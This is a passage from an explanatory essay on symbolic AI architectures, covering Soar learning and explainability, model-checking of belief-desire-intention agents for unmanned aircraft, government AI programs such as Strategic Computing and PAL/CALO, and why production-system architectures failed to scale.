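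Random choices also make Soar's behavior harder to explain. With the exploration setting in the tutorial, Soar takes the operator with the highest value 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one at random, so that it keeps testing the alternatives. The robot may take the corridor on its sixth trip only because Soar picked that operator at random.

A log of every trip would settle the matter for this robot. It would help less with the Eaters agent, whose values came from 12,000 moves. The agent's value for bonus food, 50.12, is much higher than the 10 points the food earned because it includes what the agent could expect to eat afterwards. A reader can see that the agent prefers bonus food, but would have trouble checking whether the value should be 50 or 40.

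Laird suggested in 2006 that episodic memory could help an agent answer questions such as "Why did you go left instead of right?" The mail robot could retrieve its earlier trips and report that two of them were slow. That would be useful, but the robot couldn't check that those trips accounted for its choice, because its rules can't read the learned values. Debrief explained a simulated pilot's decisions by making them again. In an agent with learned values, the second decision might not match the first if the values had changed since the mission.

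Learning also makes behaviour harder to foresee. Someone who tests the robot on Monday approves values that may have changed by Friday. Hand-written prohibitions still hold, so the people in charge can at least rule out some actions. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) addresses this problem for operators with an interface for working alongside a Soar agent that learns. In 2026 Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues published a way to translate Soar models that involve chance into PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to behave in a given way. That probability would be more useful than a trace to someone deciding whether to deploy the robot, though they would presumably have to recalculate it if the robot kept learning.

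## Can the decisions of belief-desire-intention agents be proved correct?

A proof can show that a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent always makes the required choice given its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true, that the aircraft or robot does what the agent decides, or that the requirement was the right one. TacAir-Soar's developers did not have even this limited kind of proof.

A BDI agent chooses plans using explicit records of its beliefs, its goals and what it has committed to doing. The model comes more from philosophy and everyday explanations of behaviour than from laboratory psychology, so BDI programs don't usually predict reaction times or errors as ACT-R models do.

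### Intention as commitment

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles what a person will do. Someone who decides to catch the nine o'clock train stops weighing whether to go, works out how to get to the station, and turns down a breakfast meeting that would make them miss it. They would reconsider if they heard about a strike, but they don't keep revisiting the decision. This stability is useful because people have limited time to think.

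Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this account into a formal logic in 1991. The logic has separate operators for beliefs, goals and intentions, so it can represent someone who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt, but does not intend the pain. They also distinguished degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops it if it believes success has become impossible, and an open-minded agent drops it when it no longer has the goal.

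The best degree of commitment depends on the agent's environment. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested simulated agents that scored points by reaching targets that appeared and vanished. Agents that rarely reconsidered their plans did better when the targets changed slowly, while agents that frequently reconsidered did better when the targets changed quickly.

Georgeff and Amy Lansky had already described a working program, the Procedural Reasoning System, in 1987. It chose from a library of plans that people had written in advance, and an early application was handling faults in the Space Shuttle's thrusters. In the 1990s its descendants ran two large Australian systems, OASIS and SWARMM. OASIS had one agent for each aircraft approaching Sydney airport and others that worked out the landing order. During trials it received live radar data and ran in parallel with normal air traffic control,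 which stayed in charge. SWARMM simulated fighter pilots for Australia's defence research organisation, which used it to study air combat.

### From an event to an intention

Later BDI languages, such as AgentSpeak, Jason and Gwendolen, use plans with much the same form. Each plan has a triggering event, a guard that must be true for the plan to apply, and a list of deeds to carry out. Here is a made-up plan library for an unmanned aircraft.

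| Plan | Event | Guard | Deed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The sensor warns of a collision course | The aircraft is not already turning | Turn right |
| Navigate | The route planner asks for a left turn | The aircraft is not already turning | Turn left |
| Straighten | The autopilot reports that the turn is complete | None | Fly straight |

Suppose the aircraft is flying straight when the sensor warns of a collision course. The agent adds this to its beliefs, which counts as an event, and looks for plans that the event triggers. The event triggers only Avoid, whose guard is true, so the plan is applicable. If the library also had a plan for climbing out of the way, the agent would have to choose between them, perhaps by taking the first one listed.

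When the agent adopts Avoid, it commits to turning right. The intention persists across cycles, and while it does, the agent ignores the route planner's requests because Navigate's guard is false. This is a simple version of Bratman's traveller turning down the breakfast meeting. The agent drops the intention when the autopilot reports that the turn is complete. A more elaborate agent might also reconsider during the turn, for example if the other aircraft changed course.

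### Checking every path

A model checker follows every path the system could take and tests each one against a formula, whereas even many simulator flights of this aircraft would cover only the situations that happened to come up. For this agent, a state consists of its current beliefs and intentions, and the paths branch wherever more than one event could come next.

Here the requirement is that if the agent believes it is on a collision course, it eventually intends to turn right. In symbols:

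□(B collision ⇒ ◇ I turn-right)

The box means "at every moment from now on", the diamond means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "implies". B stands for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends". *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) defines B and I exactly. An agent believes something if it follows from the program's store of beliefs, and intends something if it has that goal and has selected a plan to achieve it. The checker would therefore give the same answer if someone changed the name of the collision belief to G1.

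To keep the example small, assume that the sensor gives each warning once and withdraws it only after the aircraft has completed a right turn. The agent then has five reachable states, and the checker finds this path through them:

| Step | Event | Does the agent believe it is on a collision course? | Intention afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The route planner asks for a left turn | No | Turn left |
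| 2 | The sensor warns of a collision course | Yes | Turn left |
| 3 | The autopilot reports that the turn is complete | Yes | None |

At step 2 the warning triggers Avoid, but the guard is false because the aircraft is already turning. By step 3 the guard would be true, but the warning is no longer a new event, so nothing triggers the plan. The aircraft flies straight on without acting on the warning, which remains in its memory. This path is a counterexample that shows the programmer how the failure happens. A tester who gave warnings only in level flight would have missed it.

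The agent's commitment to the left turn was too firm. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed in 1988 that an agent should be able to override its commitments when something important comes up. If we remove Avoid's guard and make it cancel any left turn, the agent has only three reachable states. It believes it is on a collision course in only one of them, and it intends to turn right in that state, so the property holds.

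But the repaired agent still loses any request from the route planner that arrives during a right turn, and may never get back on course. The checker doesn't report this because the formula doesn't include the route.

Real agents have far more states. Twenty independent yes-or-no beliefs allow more than a million combinations, and each further belief doubles the number. This growth is called the state-space explosion, and *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns that people must choose models and properties carefully to avoid it.

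### Unmanned aircraft and the rules of the air

An aircraft manufacturer normally doesn't have to prove that the pilot will make good decisions, because pilots need their own licences. If a program replaces the pilot, someone has to show that its decisions are acceptable. Researchers in Liverpool and at Daresbury Laboratory therefore tried checking a program against Britain's Rules of the Air, which pilots have to follow.

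*Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) starts with three rules. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on, make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and never taxi without permission. The first two can conflict. Webster, Fisher and colleagues wrote an agent with 36 plans in Gwendolen and checked it with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model. To test the method, they changed the agent so that it no longer put avoiding collisions ahead of following its route. The agent then started turning right to avoid another aircraft but turned left to navigate, and AJPF detected the error.

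These checks took minutes or hours, while checking a simpler model of the same behaviour in the model checker SPIN took milliseconds. But a proof about a separate model applies to the aircraft only if the aircraft's software matches the model. The slower checks largely remove that doubt because they run the agent's own program.

The main study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, followed in 2014. Webster, Cameron and colleagues built an agent that took a simulated aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. They checked 23 properties, some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot would do, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

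One property required the agent to delete each fuel reading eventually, so that an old figure would not remain beside a new one. AJPF found a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds, when it had reached 28 states. The agent asked for its fuel level at three points in the flight but deleted the reading at only two of them. With two readings in memory, it might have used the wrong one and approved a route for which it had too little fuel. The developers added the missing deletion to one plan and ran the check again. AJPF explored 365 states and found no violation. The second check took just under two hours and executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions.

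Simulated flights had missed this error because the aircraft always had enough fuel. The error is better evidence for the method than the 2011 test, since nobody had planted it. The number of states is small partly because the agent's sensors reduce the world to a few messages, such as whether an aircraft is on a collision course.

Another property required the agent to keep its goal of completing the mission until it believed the mission was complete. Rao and Georgeff would have called this blind commitment. Webster and colleagues acknowledged that it might be better to let the agent give up on an impossible mission, but they did not do so here. AJPF therefore confirmed that the agent would keep its goal even if the mission was impossible, which the aircraft's operators might regret.

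### Are the beliefs true?

Dennis and colleagues aimed to prove only that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They left the outside world out of the proof because, they argued, nobody can model it completely, and a proof about a detailed model may depend on assumptions hidden from users. Instead, the checker gives the agent every possible combination of sensor messages, so the result holds whatever the sensors report.

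They illustrated this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for someone buried in rubble. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares that the robot has already left. At least these assumptions are explicit, so a rescue worker could object to them.

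If sensors are unreliable, a checker can calculate probabilities instead. In their 2011 work, Webster and colleagues gave the aircraft a sensor that detected 95 percent of aircraft approaching head-on. The aircraft turned right whenever it should have on only 87 percent of the paths through the model. This figure is presumably lower than 95 percent because some paths included more than one encounter. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) extends this approach by using small simulations to estimate the chances that an unmanned aircraft's actions will succeed.

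### Does the aircraft obey?

The agent only decides to avoid another aircraft. Other software plans the route and moves the controls, and most of the 2014 proofs assumed that this software worked. Webster and colleagues also modelled the aircraft's movement to check one rule, that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others. They checked a single head-on encounter with about a thousand different sensor ranges, and the rule held each time.

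They then compared the model with a more realistic flight simulator. The two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet in the model but came as close as 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the model let them change direction instantly. When the model was given a realistic rate of turn, its minimum distance fell to 929 feet. The rule still held, but both versions of the model made the manoeuvre look safer than it was, the first more so than the second.

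More realism can also make a proof less general. If the model has no positions or speeds, the checker can test the agent both with and without a collision warning. A detailed model might never produce a head-on approach, so the checker would never test the agent's response to one.

### Was it the right property?

The first version of the 2011 agent always turned right when another aircraft approached head-on, as the rule literally requires. But if the other aircraft has already begun to roll to its left, turning right makes a collision more likely, and a sensible pilot would turn left. The agent had been correctly proved to follow the rule, even in this case, where following it was dangerous. When the researchers added plans for this case, the property they had proved became false, so they rewrote it to account for the other aircraft's apparent intention.

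The 2014 formula for avoiding collisions requires the agent to switch "eventually" to its emergency phase but sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted ten minutes late would satisfy it. The formula for checking fuel before taxiing requires only that the agent have a belief about the fuel level, so an agent that believed its tank was empty would also pass.

Formulas are also easy to get wrong. In the 2011 report, the Gwendolen agent's formula for taxiing contains an extra "not", so it requires a taxiing aircraft *not* to believe it has clearance. This is presumably a misprint, since the versions for the simpler models are correct, but someone who doesn't read logic could not catch it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating the formulas into ordinary language so that the people who set the requirements can check them too.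 The paper still favours BDI agents, partly because AJPF can check the code that will actually run.

### Checking a Soar agent

Soar has no checker like AJPF that runs an agent's own rules, so researchers have translated the rules into a form that an existing checker accepts. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) did this in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* for a simulated air taxi copilot that advised the pilot, who always made the final decision. If tall buildings made the satellite position unreliable, the copilot warned the pilot and suggested another sensor. It also helped find a new landing site if the original was blocked.

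Their translator turned each rule's conditions into conditions for a change of state in the model checker nuXmv. For example, one rule proposed take-off if the aircraft was in vertical flight mode with its throttle below 0.9. The researchers then ran 24 queries on the sensor problem and 26 on the aborted landing. Some of the first counterexamples were physically impossible, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle, so they added facts about how the aircraft behaves.

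They reported nine errors found across modelling and checking. Five were faults in the copilot's design. In one, the rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. In another, the copilot could recommend a replacement sensor without checking that it was reliable. The researchers noticed this when they compared the agent with its written requirements.

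Two of the other errors were in the translation. The translator had given some variables the wrong type, and the checker then "proved" properties that should have failed. The immediate proofs made the researchers suspicious, but a subtler mistake might have gone unnoticed. The translator also simplified Soar's preferences to two levels, with priority and without, so a proof about the translated agent might not hold for a Soar program that ranks its operators on more levels.

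The 2021 copilot did not learn, so its rules stayed the same after the check. The group planned to extend its methods to agents that learn, and the Soar publications list includes a 2025 article on the subject by Ganeriwala, Narayan, Jones and colleagues.

### Learned perception and language models

A neural network can supply a BDI agent's beliefs, for example by deciding from camera images whether a runway is clear. The proof about the agent's choices still holds because it covers everything the network could report, but it doesn't show that the report is correct. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues addressed this in 2023 for a network that estimated an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. They measured how often the network made each kind of mistake and put those frequencies into a probabilistic model of the whole system. The resulting probabilities are only as reliable as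 the sample of images, and fog or fresh snow could change them.

Verification is harder if a language model chooses or writes the plans. A checker can explore a fixed library because every plan is available in advance, but a language model might produce a plan that nobody has seen. Fan and Lan include several combinations of BDI agents and language models in their 2026 review, but they found none that fully combined lasting intentions, conditions for reconsidering them and the ability to change methods partway through a task. Without explicit rules of this kind, there is no commitment for a checker to verify, even if the model's text describes one.

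Some guarantees are still possible if ordinary code stands between the language model and the controls. The checker can treat the model as a source of arbitrary proposals, just as it treats a sensor as a source of arbitrary messages. If a hand-written guard blocks every proposal to taxi unless the agent believes it has clearance, the checker can prove that the guard always works, though not that the language model will ever propose anything useful.

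## What did government programs for humanlike architectures produce?

Government programs produced useful components, a few working systems and one famous product, Siri, but not the general humanlike reasoner that the largest program promised. The architectures seldom survived, and the main exception is TacAir-Soar, the simulated combat pilot.

| Program | Sponsor and years | System in use | Research result | Company or product |
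|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | DARPA, 1983–1993 | Planning tools | Faster parallel computers, better robot driving | Parallel supercomputers |
| Simulated forces | DARPA, 1990s | TacAir-Soar, in training | General rules for teamwork | Soar Technology |
| Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) | DARPA, 2003–2011 | Parts of an Army command display | Evidence that learning helped people with office work | Siri |
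| Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) | DARPA, 2005–2006 | None reported | Designs and a set of tests | None reported |
| ICArUS | IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, 2010–2014 | None reported | Models that shared some human biases | None reported |

### A billion dollars and a pyramid

DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on its Strategic Computing program, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). The program aimed to build a computer that could see, hear, speak and think like a person, but unlike ACT-R, it wasn't based on a theory of how people think.

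Robert Kahn, the DARPA manager who conceived the program, pictured a pyramid with chip manufacturing at the bottom, new computer designs and AI software above that, and machine intelligence at the top. His director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for things the armed services could use, so he added a robot vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and battle-management software, each with a timetable.

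The plan could work only if its layers fitted together. Expert systems, for instance, had to run on the new computers and supply the reasoning for Cooper's applications. Kahn wanted to follow the research wherever it led, while Cooper wanted results by fixed dates. Both left in 1985 without resolving the disagreement. Roland counts at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. One manager wanted a single contractor to assemble the AI researchers' components, but he left before the plan was complete. A later manager, Jack Schwartz, doubted that anyone could coordinate such a complex technology. He refused to put more money into expert systems because they showed little promise.

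DARPA had already moved on to high-performance computing by the time it closed the program in June 1993. Two companies it had backed, Thinking Machines and Intel, held about two-thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers. But government auditors complained that the software was still too primitive to make such machines useful, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

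People still disagree about how badly the program failed. The defence website War on the Rocks writes of its "eventual collapse". Veterans of the program remember a valiant campaign for American leadership in computing, yet Roland notes that DARPA's directors never mention it when they list the agency's successes for Congress. By contrast, DARPA said that DART, a tool from its planning research that scheduled military transport during the Gulf War, had alone repaid thirty years of spending on AI. The fairest verdict seems to be Roland's, that the program developed some good components but failed to make the connections between them that machine intelligence needed.

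In the 1990s DARPA paid for simulated pilots such as TacAir-Soar, which only had to work inside a simulator. This was a narrower job than that of Cooper's pilot's assistant, which would have had to help a real pilot in the cockpit. Soar suited the easier job well enough for the whole architecture to go into use. The Air Force's AMBR comparison of four architectures, however, was purely research.

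### An assistant that learns

In 2003 DARPA returned to the larger ambition with PAL, which aimed to build an "enduring personalized cognitive assistant" to help decision-makers cope with many tasks and unexpected events. SRI International, a research institute in California, led the larger of PAL's two projects, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes (CALO). Carnegie Mellon led the other, RADAR.

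SRI's *Artificial intelligence* describes PAL as a five-year, $150 million project with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. DARPA's budget papers, from its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006) to its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2010), give yearly figures for PAL that add up to about $240 million for 2005 to 2011, though the later figures are estimates. SRI's figure presumably leaves out some years or costs. David Israel, one of CALO's lead researchers, told HuffPost that it was "by any measure, the largest AI program in history". Strategic Computing cost several times as much, but much of that money went to chips and computers.

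CALO was supposed to learn its user's projects, collaborators and priorities. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008) reports that by 2007 the program had demonstrated an assistant that could use this knowledge to sort email and files, prepare briefings, suggest next steps and carry out some tasks itself. CALO was also meant to explain what it was doing, so legibility was one of the program's goals.

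Its calendar agent, PTIME, took typed requests such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", an example from *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018). PTIME turned the request into constraints on the time, place and people, and could relax any of them if no schedule satisfied them all. It could also move existing meetings. It typically displayed ten possible schedules, some because they looked best and others because they offered a real alternative. When the user picked one, PTIME used the choice to update its model of the user's preferences.

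CALO imitated a human assistant's job more than a human assistant's mind. Some of its machinery was humanlike, since its task manager ran on SPARK, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) system descended from the Procedural Reasoning System. But CALO as a whole combined very different components, many of them statistical, and it was not designed to predict human reaction times or mistakes.

### CALO's yearly exam

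Each year an independent evaluator tested whether CALO had learned anything useful. Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, who built and tested PTIME, describe the procedure in *Evaluating Intelligent Knowledge Systems* (2016).

The evaluator first wrote question templates, about 60 of them on time management, and showed them to the developers. Staff then used CALO for a week on realistic work in a special office. Afterwards the evaluator chose some templates and filled in each one three times with details from that week. Two versions of CALO answered the same questions, one with what it had learned and a baseline with that learning removed. Each answer earned between 0 and 4 points.

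One template asked CALO to rank five possible times for a meeting. An arbitrator with access to everyone's calendars and preferences decided the correct order. Suppose, to make up an answer, it was 10 am, 10:30 am, 3 pm, 7 am, 8 pm, and CALO swapped the last two. Five times make ten pairs, and CALO has put nine pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. The score was

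(tau + 1) × 2

which here gives 3.6 out of 4.

The formula gave substantial credit for guessing. A ranking with no relation to the correct one has a tau of 0 and still earns 2 points, so random guessing would average half marks. On questions with only two answers, a baseline that always gave the first would have a 3/8 chance of being right exactly twice in three tries. It would then score 67 percent, more than the developers' target for the version that learned. It would also have a 1/8 chance of being right all three times. With so few questions (nine of those chosen in the project's second year concerned PTIME), luck could hide real learning or make it appear where there was none.

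Faults elsewhere in CALO also affected the results. If another component used too much memory and slowed everything down, people used PTIME less, so it had less to learn from. The testers were SRI's own staff, for legal reasons. Some of the correct answers depended on the evaluator's judgement. The evaluator and DARPA's monitors accepted the results as valid. DARPA's budget papers list annual experiments among PAL's achievements but give no scores.

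The exam was better at detecting learning than at showing whether anyone would want the assistant. A program can get better at ranking meeting times and still take longer to use than an ordinary calendar. Yorke-Smith reports that the developers later thought the evaluation had paid too little attention to usefulness and usability.

RADAR's test came closer to this question. Participants took over planning a conference after something had gone wrong, and had to deal with a backlog of email. *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2007) compared people who had ordinary office tools with people who had RADAR, with or without its learning, and found that learning improved overall performance. This is stronger evidence than a score for the software alone, because it measures what people accomplished with the software.

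### What went into Siri?

SRI set up Siri as a separate company in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010. SRI's *Siri* traces the technology to CALO and to joint work with EPFL, a Swiss technical university. HuffPost more cautiously calls CALO the "inspiration and model" for Siri and notes that such a product was never the project's mission. Carnegie Mellon University says Siri came partly from its own researchers' work.

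The clearest technical link is the active ontology, which Didier Guzzoni developed at EPFL with Adam Cheyer of SRI, who later co-founded Siri. An active ontology describes a subject as a network of concepts with rules attached. For restaurants, the concepts might include a cuisine, a place and a time. The system uses the rules to find these in the user's words, identify what is missing, and send the request to a suitable online service. People could read and extend such a network, but they had to build one for each subject.

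Siri therefore kept a readable component and a general idea of what an assistant should do, but dropped most of CALO's machinery for learning about one person's working life. It also got its speech recognition from another company, Nuance. These were sensible choices for a product meant for millions of phones, but they make Siri's success poor evidence that CALO worked as a whole.

According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), a reporter suggested to SRI's Norman Winarsky that $150 million was a lot for taxpayers to spend on technology that had ended up inside Apple. Winarsky disputed several parts of this and argued that acquisitions naturally result from the way SRI creates companies. DARPA says that the Army also built elements of PAL into Command Post of the Future, which combines different streams of information in one display. Salesforce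 bought another descendant of PAL, the calendar app Tempo, in 2015 and shut it down.

### Designs without a second phase

BICA's approach was closer to ACT-R than PAL's was. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007), which calls the program Bio-Inspired Cognition, describes architectures that combined neuroscience and cognitive psychology with symbolic AI. The teams produced designs, and their work led to SAL, which combined ACT-R with the neural network Leabra. The program also produced a "cognitive decathlon", a set of tests for separate skills such as visual perception and memory. DARPA had planned to build and test the designs in later phases, but the 2007 sheet lists only finished work for BICA, while it lists many plans for the programs beside it.

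The sheet gives no reason. The figures don't fit a lack of money very well, although Congress had cut DARPA's cognitive computing budget two years running. In 2006 DARPA planned to spend $63.0 million on PAL in the following fiscal year, and $33.1 million on a group of three programs that included BICA. A year later PAL's figure had fallen to $33.0 million, while the group's was unchanged. DARPA apparently kept the group's money and spent it on the other two programs, which concerned machine learning. This was probably a choice about what to fund, although the budget doesn't show BICA's share separately. Researchers kept using the name BICA for a series of conferences.

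In 2010, IARPA's ICArUS program took up a related idea, calling for brain-based models of how intelligence analysts make sense of incomplete evidence. The models were meant to reproduce human biases as well as successes. In some of the tasks, people studied past attacks on a map and estimated which group was behind a new one. Christian Lebiere and colleagues reported in 2013 that an ACT-R model showed several of the same biases as people, including sticking too closely to a first estimate. This was a success by the program's standard, though a different mechanism might produce the same biases.

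The Office of Naval Research, which pays for much of the US Navy's basic research, supported ACT-R and Soar through a long series of grants, without a grand plan of this kind. It also helped pay for Anderson's LISP tutor. ACT-R and Soar have outlasted all the programs in the table. Other sponsors supported them too, so their survival isn't due to the Navy alone, but steady grants seem to have suited them better than a deadline for machine intelligence. A research group could spend years on one theory without having to connect it to everyone else's chips and software.

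### Paying for inspectable reasoning again

DARPA announced its current attempt, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), in 2022. The program combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning to give people better grounds for trusting an autonomous system. In one test problem, an uncrewed aircraft has to work out what is happening in a crowded city. ANSR aims for evidence that the system will behave acceptably and doesn't require it to reason like a person, so its aims are closer to those of the work on verified BDI agents than to those of BICA.

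One result of ANSR-funded research is Ctrl-G, which Honghua Zhang, Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues published in 2024. It makes a language model's text obey a written constraint, such as including certain words or staying within a set length. A second, simpler model estimates how likely each possible next word is to leave the constraint achievable, and Ctrl-G uses these estimates to steer the language model. Human judges found passages written this way by a fairly small model satisfactory considerably more often than GPT-4's. A user can read the constraint and rely on the text to meet it, but the constraint doesn't explain why the language model chose the rest of its words.

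## Why did production-system architectures not scale in capability?

Production-system architectures failed to scale mainly because people had to supply the concepts and most of the knowledge, and neither faster computers nor more experience relieved them of that work. Here, a system scales if it becomes more capable as it gets more knowledge, data or computation, without a matching increase in human labour. A program that gains one skill for every month someone spends writing rules does not meet that definition.

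Researchers have also blamed slow matching, poor perception, weak learning and small budgets. They investigated slow matching most thoroughly, and largely fixed it.

### The cost of matching

Suppose a rule has five conditions and ten items in working memory could satisfy each one. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible combinations, and the program may have to check a large share of them. Most production systems use Rete, an algorithm Charles Forgy developed in the 1970s, which stores partial matches between cycles and recomputes only what has changed. This saves a lot of time, but a poorly structured rule can still produce an enormous number of partial matches.

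Learning made things worse, because every learned rule is one more rule to check. In 1988 Steven Minton called this the utility problem. He judged the rules that his planning program, PRODIGY, learned by a simple sum:

utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking it

If a rule saves 200 milliseconds but applies to only one decision in 50, it saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision. If checking whether it applies takes 6 milliseconds at each decision, the rule slows the program down. PRODIGY estimated these quantities and discarded rules that took more time to check than they saved.

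*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* divides the problem in two: a single rule may be very expensive to match, or many cheap rules may add up. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, studied the expensive rules that Soar learned through chunking. They compared eight tasks before and after learning, including these four:

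| Task | Rules learned | Steps after learning | Time per step | Total matching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times fewer | 25 times longer | 4 times longer |
| Eight-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 11 | 6.5 times fewer | 7 times longer | About the same |
| Water jugs | 11 | 9 times fewer | 1.8 times longer | 5 times shorter |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 12 times fewer | 1.1 times longer | 10 times shorter |

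In the magic-square task, just five new rules made Soar four times slower, although it needed far fewer steps. Tambe and colleagues found only four such cases among several dozen tasks in Soar's history, but nobody could guarantee that the next task would avoid the same slowdown.

Their remedy was to restrict how programmers could describe a task. If a map lists three roads out of every town, a rule that looks for a route through five towns has to follow three times as many paths with each further town. In the restricted language, an object can have only one value for each property, so the paths can't branch inside the matcher. The computation needed to match a rule then grows only in proportion to its number of conditions. The program still has to consider the three roads, but it does so in ordinary problem-solving steps, which Soar's other rules can guide or cut short, as they couldn't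 with a search inside the matcher.

Robert Doorenbos worked on the other half of the problem, the slowdown of standard matchers as rules accumulated. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993) describes several Soar programs that learned very large numbers of rules, one of them 113,938. Much of the matchers' wasted work went into rules that couldn't match. If a rule needs a disk card and a free slot, and there is no disk card in memory, the matcher gains nothing by processing each new free slot for that rule. Doorenbos's matcher temporarily skipped such updates. At first this let two of his programs pass 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. A year later, in *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (1994), he reported the same for five out of seven. In his thesis, *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995), the improved matcher greatly reduced or eliminated the utility problem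 in all his test programs.

So by 1995 a large number of rules was no longer a serious obstacle in itself. Laird reports that matching still takes much more computation as working memory grows, which is one reason Soar keeps its long-term facts outside working memory. But he also reports that Soar has made decisions in real time with millions, and sometimes tens of millions, of items in its long-term memories.

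Matching was probably not the main obstacle, because much more capable programs did not follow. The largest systems Laird lists are still the simulated pilots of the 1990s, with TacAir-Soar at just over 8,000 rules. Doorenbos's programs each learned their rules from a long series of generated problems in a single domain. Learning 100,000 rules about scheduling can make a program schedule faster, but it doesn't enable the program to do unrelated tasks such as flying an aircraft.

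### Hours per rule

Nobody seems to have kept careful records of how long a rule takes to write, but the histories of R1, TacAir-Soar and Cyc allow a rough estimate. The table assumes 2,000 working hours per person per year.

| Project | Recorded effort | Hours per item |
|---|---|---|
| R1, demonstration version | 250 rules in about 4 months | 2.7 for each full-time developer |
| R1, rewritten version | 500 rules in 4 person-months | 1.3 |
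| TacAir-Soar, to early 1995 | 1,700 rules in about 2 years | 2.4 for each full-time developer |
| Cyc | 30 million assertions in 2,000 person-years | 0.13 |

If five people worked full time on TacAir-Soar, each rule took about 12 person-hours, including the interviews, testing and arguments over tactics. At that rate, 100,000 rules would take 600 person-years. This estimate leaves out maintenance, which was a heavy burden for XCON.

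Cyc was the largest attempt to get past this bottleneck by entering the knowledge by hand. Lenat had watched his program AM run out of interesting things to do once it had exhausted the heuristics he had given it. He concluded that a program needs an enormous stock of common sense, such as the fact that people can't be in two places at once, before it can learn much for itself. In 1984 he started having people write it down. He expected that once Cyc had enough, it would read ordinary texts and acquire the rest on its own.

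In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, which took some $200 million and 2,000 person-years. (Assertions include simple facts as well as rules, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.) Cyc never reached the point where it could take over the work of expanding its own knowledge. Its known commercial uses were tasks such as combining databases and answering queries, which more conventional software also does. Lenat's company stayed in business for decades, so its customers presumably got something they wanted. But Cyc never established itself on public benchmarks, and few outside researchers used it, so there is little independent evidence of what its common-sense knowledge achieved.

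Cyc is evidence that the expense of writing rules was not the only obstacle to scaling. Its assertions were cheap, at about eight minutes or seven dollars each, but adding more did not make the next ones noticeably easier to acquire without people. The developers also had to write more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules because general logical inference over so many assertions was too slow. In 2023 Lenat and Gary Marcus argued that Cyc's explicit reasoning could still make language models more trustworthy, which may be right but is a much smaller role than Lenat had planned.

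### Where the symbols came from

A rule about obstacles is useful only once something can recognise an obstacle. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues had connected Soar to a camera and a robot arm, but separate software turned the camera's signal into the position, orientation and identity of each block. In *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (1989), they admitted that this "finesses" hard problems such as working out shapes, identifying objects and deciding where to look.

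*A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research*, by Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos, surveyed 84 architectures and found that many worked in simulations or in tidy surroundings with easily recognised objects. They also noted a gap between this work and mainstream computer vision research.

That gap mattered much more after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The network learned which visual features to use and beat systems with hand-designed features by a wide margin. People still supplied the labels, and Serov (2026), in *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, criticizes both approaches on these grounds, arguing that a fixed set of symbols limits what a symbolic program can perceive and that a set of training photographs fixes in advance what a network's input will mean. But a person can label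 a photograph in seconds without understanding the program, and the features learned from one set of photographs turned out to be useful for many other tasks.

Soar can now take its symbols from a neural network, which removes some of the labour. But poor perception can't be the whole explanation, because programs also failed to scale in scheduling, algebra and computer configuration, which don't require perception.

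### Why chunking was not enough

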